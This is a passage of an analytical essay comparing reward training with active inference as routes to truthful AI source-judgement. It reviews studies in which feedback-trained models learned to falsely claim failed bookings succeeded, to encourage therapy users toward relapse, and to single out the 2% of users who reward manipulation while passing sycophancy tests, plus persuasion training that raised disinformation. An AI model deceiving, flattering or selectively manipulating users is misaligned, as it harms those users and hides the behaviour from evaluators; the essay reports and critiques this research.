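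OpenAI's account is valuable because it concerns a deployed product, but it is weak evidence about cause. OpenAI calls it an early assessment. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. The model held conversations with users played by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

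In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

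The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Training evidently hadn't removed its ability to give good advice, but had taught it to vary its advice according to what each user would reward.

In its written reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes misread the user's description to do so. We can't tell from this text alone whether training changed the model's beliefs or only its claims. The same is true of the simulated shop assistant that claimed product features it knew nothing about.

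Ordinary safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. When another model screened out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking. Existing tests for sycophancy often showed no change. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same on these tests as the original.

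Williams and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so their results don't indicate how often real feedback would cause such behaviour. They themselves call one of the four scenarios unrealistic. The 2% result makes realism less important, though, because it requires only that a few real users reward bad answers and that the model can recognise those users.

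### Writing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience in competition with another writer. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personas read two versions and chose one. With one training method, the model learned to imitate the winning versions. With the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

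A third model then checked the texts against the original material. The table gives the percentage it flagged as false or misleading.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
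| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

In El and Zou's most striking result, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%. The version of Qwen with the higher rate beat the original model in 57.5% of contests. One of its posts said an attack had killed 80 people, while the source article said at least 78.

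Two other comparisons in the paper's abstract mix results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is from Llama and the second is from Qwen. It also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are from Llama, but from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

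Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often. The design may explain why accuracy could rise or fall. The audience read the two posts but not the article behind them, so an invented detail could hurt a post's chances only if it sounded implausible. The reward therefore depended little on accuracy, which changed with whatever style won and fell in most cases.

El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. In 925 choices between sales texts by the trained and original versions of Llama, participants preferred the trained version's text 56.2% of the time. The trained model was therefore more persuasive to real readers as well as simulated ones, though the participants didn't have to use the products.

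### When users find out later

Defenders of engagement as a reward can reply that people who have been misled eventually find out and leave, so a system that maximises long-term use has to be accurate. This is right under some conditions, and the ranking example can be extended to find them. Suppose each click on a false post costs the site x later clicks on average, because some readers discover the falsehood and visit less. The total number of clicks to expect from showing a post is then

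click rate × [1 − (1 − probability of truth) × x]

This is 0.08 × (1 − 0.9x) for the false post and 0.05 × (1 − 0.1x) for the true one, so the true post is better for the site if x is above about 0.45. If half of the misled readers find out and each then makes five fewer clicks, x is 2.5 and the true post is much better. But if only a tenth of those lost clicks fall within the period the developer measures, x is in effect 0.25, and the false post scores higher, at 0.062 compared with 0.049.

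How long the developer has to wait for a user to discover a falsehood depends on what the falsehood is. A customer whose flight booking doesn't exist will find out at the airport, perhaps weeks later, but the conversations in Williams and colleagues' booking scenario lasted only two turns. The researchers tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to be informative. Someone who gets the wrong date for a *Prison Break* premiere may never find out, however long the developer waits.

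Even when users find out that they were misled, the reward changes only if they then behave differently in a way the developer records. Developers can track return visits, but people may return to a site that misleads them in ways they like. Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users keep coming back. Readers felt happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

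The GPT-4o case gives the reply some support. Users complained within days of the update. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI first explained that it had relied too much on immediate feedback and underestimated longer-term patterns in what users want. However, users usually can't detect a confident factual error from the conversation alone, as they can with flattery.

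Return visits are also an imprecise signal. If about half of users normally return, a developer needs roughly 39,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between two versions of a system, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The comparison would show which version kept more users, but not which answers had misled them. To find those answers, the developer would have to link each answer to its consequences, for example by asking users to rate it again after the trip or the exam.

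Delayed ratings would still count every undiscovered error as a success, which could teach a system to prefer errors that nobody discovers. The booking assistant made a similar switch when screening caught its lies. To prevent this, a developer would need to have a sample of answers independently checked, including ones users liked, and make the results part of the reward.

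## Whether the comparison with the brain holds for machines

A developer who adds independent checks to a reward is still training by reward. Friston and other advocates of active inference want to replace that method, and they argue for this partly by comparing AI systems with brains on attention, hallucination and learning from one's own actions.

### Attention and precision

Some predictive-coding theorists describe attention in the brain as control of precision, so that attending to a sound means giving its prediction errors more weight. Transformers also have a component called attention, but the shared name does not show that they too weigh information by its precision.

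For each token, a transformer computes a query, q, which is a list of d numbers. It compares the query with a key, k, computed for every token it can read. The score for token i is

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

where q · kᵢ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The transformer then uses these weights to average another list, called the value, over all the tokens.

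This is a weighted average, as in the thermometer example, but the weights depend on how well each key matches the query. If the query concerns a release date, a date on a web page might score 3 and the page's menu 1, which gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A false date can match the query just as well as a true one. The formula has no term for variance or for a source's past errors.

Training could still produce keys that carry this information. If each score equalled the logarithm of a source's precision, softmax would return the precision weights. The two thermometers had precisions of 1 and 0.25, whose logarithms are 0 and −1.39. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and with readings of 10 and 16 as the values, the output is 11.2, as before. But precisions of 100 and 25 would give the same weights, even though the variance of the combined estimate would be 0.008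 instead of 0.8, so the network would have to represent overall certainty some other way.

Softmax also treats a copy as new evidence unless the network learns otherwise. Two conflicting tables with equal scores each get half the weight, but if one appears twice, its copies together get two thirds. This resembles the repetition effect Schuster and colleagues found, but they measured models' answers, so other parts of the network could also have caused it.

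There is some evidence that transformers can learn to weigh information well. Guo and colleagues' small transformer learned to follow an informative source and ignore an uninformative one, but a reward for agreement later spoiled this. *The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) cites work by Müller and colleagues in which transformers closely approximated complicated Bayesian posteriors. These results concern the networks' outputs, so they don't establish that the attention weights represented reliability.

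### Hallucination and psychosis

On one common account of psychosis, people hallucinate when the brain treats its expectations as too precise compared with the senses. In the earlier example, a learner expected 10 with a variance of 4, observed 15 with a variance of 1, and moved its belief to 14. If it had wrongly treated the variance of its expectation as 0.25, the gain would have been 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and its belief would have moved only to 11.

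A language model makes a similar mistake if it is given a broadcaster's schedule and still answers "May 30" because its training text made that date seem likely. The hallucinations that Kalai and colleagues explain are different because the model has no incoming signal to underweight, as when a user asks for a stranger's birthday without supplying a document.

Overly strong expectations also can't explain why Gemma overreacted to contrary advice. Psychiatric theories have the same difficulty, since some attribute delusions to giving too much weight to prediction errors, which makes coincidences seem meaningful. People who hear voices often experience them as real, whereas a model can state a falsehood with answer probabilities so low that they predict it would have abstained if given the option.

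*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) offers an explanation that fits language models better. It compares pretraining to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to a different year, setting and speaker. Someone who hears a character draw a sword and denounce heretics can't tell whether the scene is history, fantasy or a video game. A system that has to continue such fragments must be ready to predict from any of these worlds, so we should expect some hallucination. The paper suggests presenting training documents in a more stable context. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' source tags and Bengio and colleagues' plan to record who said what, and when, would both add such context.

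Kulveit and colleagues also point out that a model's output becomes part of its input. If a model invents an expert in its first paragraph, the invention is part of the text from which it predicts the second. They liken this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people attribute their own actions to an outside force. Kumaran and colleagues' advice experiment only partly supports this comparison, because Gemma became more confident when it saw its own earlier answer but usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had planted.

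### Acting and learning from it

Kulveit and colleagues think language models differ from active inference agents mainly in how they learn from acting. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once. A model's outputs also change the world, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them and feed them into other software. But in 2023 developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and the effects of one model's outputs mostly didn't reach the next one's training.

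The paper predicted three ways in which this loop might close. Text written by models could get into the training data of later models, developers could fine-tune models on conversations with users, or they could update a model continuously while people used it. GPT-4o learned from users' reactions, since OpenAI used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train it.

Within a conversation, a model's output already feeds back into its input, one token at a time. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit accepts this but says that conversations don't normally update the model. He guesses that a system trained mostly on text it didn't help produce will have trouble learning cause and effect properly later.

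Reinforcement learning on a model's own actions answers much of the objection about the missing loop, but only during training and only where the feedback depends on the truth. An assistant that writes queries, reads the results and has its answer checked produces its own training data. The reward can adjust its choice of queries as well as its answers, so it can learn that visiting a broadcaster's site tends to lead to the right date for the return of *Prison Break*. If it never gets feedback on whether the date was right, it learns nothing about its sources from the search.

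Kulveit and colleagues expect acting to give models more self-awareness. They imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Waving would be the quickest way for that person to find themselves on the screens. A model that recognised its own effects on the world might also recognise its own text, which would help it judge sources. Without that ability, judging sources could become harder when models' output is published and reaches later models. If a model wrongly tells many users "May 30" and some of them post it, its successor will find the same mistake on several pages that look independent.

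### A safe act and an informative one

Active inference agents choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy, written G. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives it in a form equivalent to

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

Information gain is how much the agent's observations will change its beliefs about the world. The agent's preferences are probabilities, which are higher for the observations it wants more. The last term is the average logarithm of these probabilities.

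Suppose an assistant thinks the two *Prison Break* pages are equally likely to be right. It can send a hedged reply now, or check the broadcaster's schedule first and reply later. Its preferences give a probability of 0.4 to the immediate reply and 0.3 to each of the two delayed replies, one for each date.

| Act | Expected information gain | Expected log preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply now | 0 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 | 0.92 |
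| Check the schedule | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | 0.51 |

If only its preferences counted, the assistant would reply now, but the information it would gain makes checking the better choice. If it were already 95% sure of one page, checking would bring an information gain of only 0.20. G would then be 1.01, and the assistant would reply at once.

The table assumes that the schedule is always right. If the assistant believed that it was right only 80% of the time, the expected information gain from an even start would fall to 0.19, and checking would no longer be worthwhile. To calculate the expected free energy, G, the agent needs an estimate of how reliable the schedule is. The calculation doesn't supply this estimate, so the agent has to learn it or get it from its designer. An agent that wrongly believes the schedule is infallible will consult it too often and trust it too much.

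An ideal reward-maximiser would also check the schedule if the information could improve its later decisions enough. In active inference, information has value even when no later decision depends on it. This helps when nobody can foresee what the information will be useful for. It also means that settling any other question about the world with two equally likely answers, however trivial, would be worth the same 0.69.

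### The case for replacing reward

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) defines intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for one's own model of the world. An agent does this by revising its beliefs to fit observations and by acting to bring about the observations preferred under its model. On this view, curiosity is part of being intelligent and needs no special bonus to encourage it. The white paper sets out a vision for the next decade and beyond, with the long-term goal of a network of people and machines that share beliefs. All its authors list an affiliation with VERSES.

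Wen, who works at IBM, argues on practical grounds that designers of reward-trained agents have to write a suitable reward for every kind of task, which moves the work from collecting data to engineering rewards. Wen proposes an agent that uses a language model as its model of the world and chooses actions by their expected free energy.

In Wen's example, a laboratory assistant is told to complete an enzyme test efficiently, and the mixture unexpectedly turns acidic. An agent rewarded for speed might add a strong base at once and splash it. The active inference agent compares three plans, with a G of 0.2 for measuring the acidity and then adding base carefully, 0.4 for asking a human and 0.6 for adding base immediately. It chooses the plan with the lowest G, so it measures first.

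These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The comparison is also uneven, because Wen gives the active inference agent preferences against spills but rewards the other agent only for speed. A reward-maximiser penalised enough for spills would also have a reason to measure first. Wen acknowledges that hybrids of active inference and reinforcement learning haven't matched pure reinforcement learning on large problems such as Go and protein folding.

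*AXIOM* (2025), a paper from the company VERSES, reports that an active inference system of the same name learned simple video games within 10,000 steps of play, using fewer parameters than the deep reinforcement learning systems it was compared with. These are the company's own claims, and it designed the games. If independent tests confirm them, they would show that AXIOM learns the rules of small games quickly, but not that it can decide which of two conflicting pages to believe.

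### Where the preferences come from

An active inference agent still needs to be told what to want. Kulveit explains in Filan's interview that, without something that acts as a preference, such an agent would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable. The theory usually supplies the preference as a "fixed prior", a belief that evidence can't change. For example, a body with a fixed prior that it is at its normal temperature will act to warm up when it gets cold, because it can't revise that belief.

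A designer has to give a machine such expectations, which animals got from evolution. Wen complains that engineers can't anticipate every hazard that a reward should penalise, but a designer who writes preferences such as "avoid spills" into an agent can't anticipate every hazard either. Wen replies that people could state broad preferences in ordinary language and the agent could work out what they imply. That might reduce the work, but a developer could do the same for a reward-trained agent by using a language model to interpret broad instructions.

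The same choice determines whether the agent has an incentive to be truthful. An agent that prefers to observe satisfied users has an incentive to flatter them, much like one rewarded for thumbs-up ratings. The information term would encourage the agent to find out which page is right, but wouldn't by itself make it tell the user.

### When active inference becomes reward maximisation

The two approaches also overlap mathematically. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, turn rewards into preferences by giving a state with reward R a preference proportional to

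exp(βR)

where β sets how strongly the agent wants reward. With two states worth 1 and 0, the preferences are 0.73 and 0.27 when β is 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 when β is 5. As β grows without limit, all the preference goes to the states with the most reward.

The paper proves that in this limit, an agent that knows how its actions change the world and minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans earn the same reward, the agent chooses the one that leaves the most varied futures open. The result also holds when the agent must infer the state of the world from incomplete observations, as it must when it judges a source.

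The standard version of active inference maximises reward only when planning one step ahead. It scores a first move by adding up exp(−G) over all the plans that begin with it. Suppose one move begins a single plan with a G of 1, and another begins two plans with a G of 1.2 each. The first move scores 0.37 and the second 0.60, so the agent takes the second, although the best plan, the one with the lowest G, begins with the first. A later version, called sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will also choose well at each later step. It maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

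If reward maximisation is a limiting case of active inference, an agent can in principle maximise reward and still track uncertainty, because in that limit it still infers hidden states by Bayes' rule. This counts against the claim that reward-trained systems can never judge reliability. But the theorem describes ideal agents with a correct model of the world, and a network trained on a finite number of rewards may never learn such a model.

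*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) defends active inference as the more general theory, arguing that it includes reinforcement learning as a limit and the reverse isn't true. Kulveit is less sure that either is more fundamental, and says that one could also describe active inference as reinforcement learning with extra terms for information. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) goes further than both and claims that any reinforcement learning agent meeting its assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. If so, you can't tell from such an agent's behavior which theory its designers used.

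Active inference may still have practical advantages. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues cite simulations in which it performed at least as well as reinforcement learning, and markedly better in volatile environments. A source whose accuracy changes is a kind of volatile environment, so active inference is worth testing with real documents.

### A disputed derivation

Advocates often say curiosity follows from a deeper principle, that living things minimise free energy. Ordinary variational free energy applies to observations an agent has already made. It equals complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far the agent's beliefs have moved from where they started and accuracy is how well the new beliefs explain the data. An agent that minimises it explains what it sees while changing its beliefs as little as possible.

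*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that extending this quantity into the future in the most natural way discourages exploration, because a large expected change of mind then counts against an action. Expected free energy is this natural extension minus the expected information gain. In the *Prison Break* example, adding the information gain of 0.69 back raises the score for checking the schedule from 0.51 to 1.20, while the score for replying now stays at 0.92, so the agent would no longer check. Curiosity therefore comes from the choice to subtract information gain, which free energy minimisation alone doesn't require.

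Millidge and colleagues propose another objective based on the difference between predicted and desired futures. It keeps the curiosity and has a clearer justification. All three also co-wrote the 2022 white paper, so their criticism comes from within the field.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, found that the four common formulas for expected free energy aren't always interchangeable. One starting definition leads to all four but has no rigorous justification. Another is justified but leads to only two, neither of which is the version with information gain.

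Champion and colleagues also show that a designer can't always specify preferences for both the world and the agent's observations. Suppose a sensor reports the true state, "yes" or "no", 60% of the time, and a designer wants the agent to observe "yes" 80% of the time. Even if the true state were always "yes", the sensor would report "yes" only 60% of the time. The matching preferences over states would need probabilities of 2 for "yes" and −1 for "no", which are impossible. Champion and colleagues stress that working active inference programs still exist, because a program can use one kind of preference and the formula that goes with it.

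Friston and others offered a new foundation in 2023. According to Champion and colleagues, it makes the formulas agree when random fluctuations are negligible and the agent's observations leave almost no doubt about the state of the world. Judging sources matters most when observations leave doubt, so the new foundation doesn't cover the case at issue here. The definition of expected free energy is still debated, and *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) revisits it. An engineer can still use the formula simply because it works.

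### Thermostats and predictions

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes makes the more basic objection that the principle is true by definition of anything that maintains itself, so it can't explain how a particular brain or machine works. A thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature in the sense that it switches on a heater to bring one about. But treating it as a feedback system is a quicker way to work out what happens if it sticks, or if two thermostats control one heater. A weather-forecasting computer makes predictions in the ordinary sense, and Byrnes thinks that using "prediction" for both hides what is special about the brain's cortex.

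A system can therefore fit a free-energy description without estimating how reliable anything is. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) similarly warns that, although minimum free energy under exact inference equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, this identity is not evidence that a system has a model or updates beliefs.

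Byrnes also argues that prediction and action need different learning algorithms. A learner that makes a wrong prediction can then observe what the right one would have been, but after a bad action it can't observe which other action would have gone well, so it has to try alternatives and compare rewards. This argument supports premise 2, that brains learn about the world and about reward by different mechanisms, better than does a theory that describes both as minimising free energy. Most language models are also trained in both ways, first to predict text and then on reward.

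The 2023 reply accepts that the free energy principle is a mathematical framework but says that active inference makes substantive claims about how agents choose. It concedes that papers in the field often move from one to the other without a convincing argument. As evidence that the theory is useful, the reply cites DishBrain, an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish showed signs of learning to play the video game *Pong* within five minutes. The researchers used ideas from active inference to design the feedback, but another theory of learning might also explain the result.

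A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that his complaints about the free energy principle would also count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of physics that is plainly useful. Byrnes answers that physicists can hardly avoid Hamiltonian mechanics when they solve practical problems, but that every specific claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms is easier to explain without the free energy principle.

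### Exploring an unfamiliar world

Prakash and Friston claim in their essay that a curious machine would need active inference instead of reinforcement learning. ARC-AGI-3, a test released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, provides a partial check of this claim. It puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments.

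The ARC Prize Foundation reports a best score of 0.50% for AI systems around the test's release. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, so scores depend heavily on the harness.

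These are language models whose training includes reinforcement learning, so the claim that such systems can't explore no longer fits the evidence. The scores don't show how the models explore. The models may seek out information deliberately or recognise patterns from games described in their training text. The scores also don't show how much of this ability comes from reward and how much from text prediction.

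Exploring well is also a different skill from judging sources. A system that presses a button in a game and sees a door open has observed the result itself, rather than relying on a claim that could be false. It may misunderstand why the door opened, but it can usually test its explanation by acting again. The reader of a web page can't make the reported event happen again, and the page's author may be mistaken, lying or copying from someone else.

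More exploration can make an assistant's judgement worse. Suppose an assistant starts with two equally likely dates and finds five pages that all give the same one, each from a site that is right 70% of the time. If it treats the pages as independent, it will calculate odds of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, in favour of that date and be 98.6% confident. But if four of the pages copied the fifth, it should be only 70% confident.
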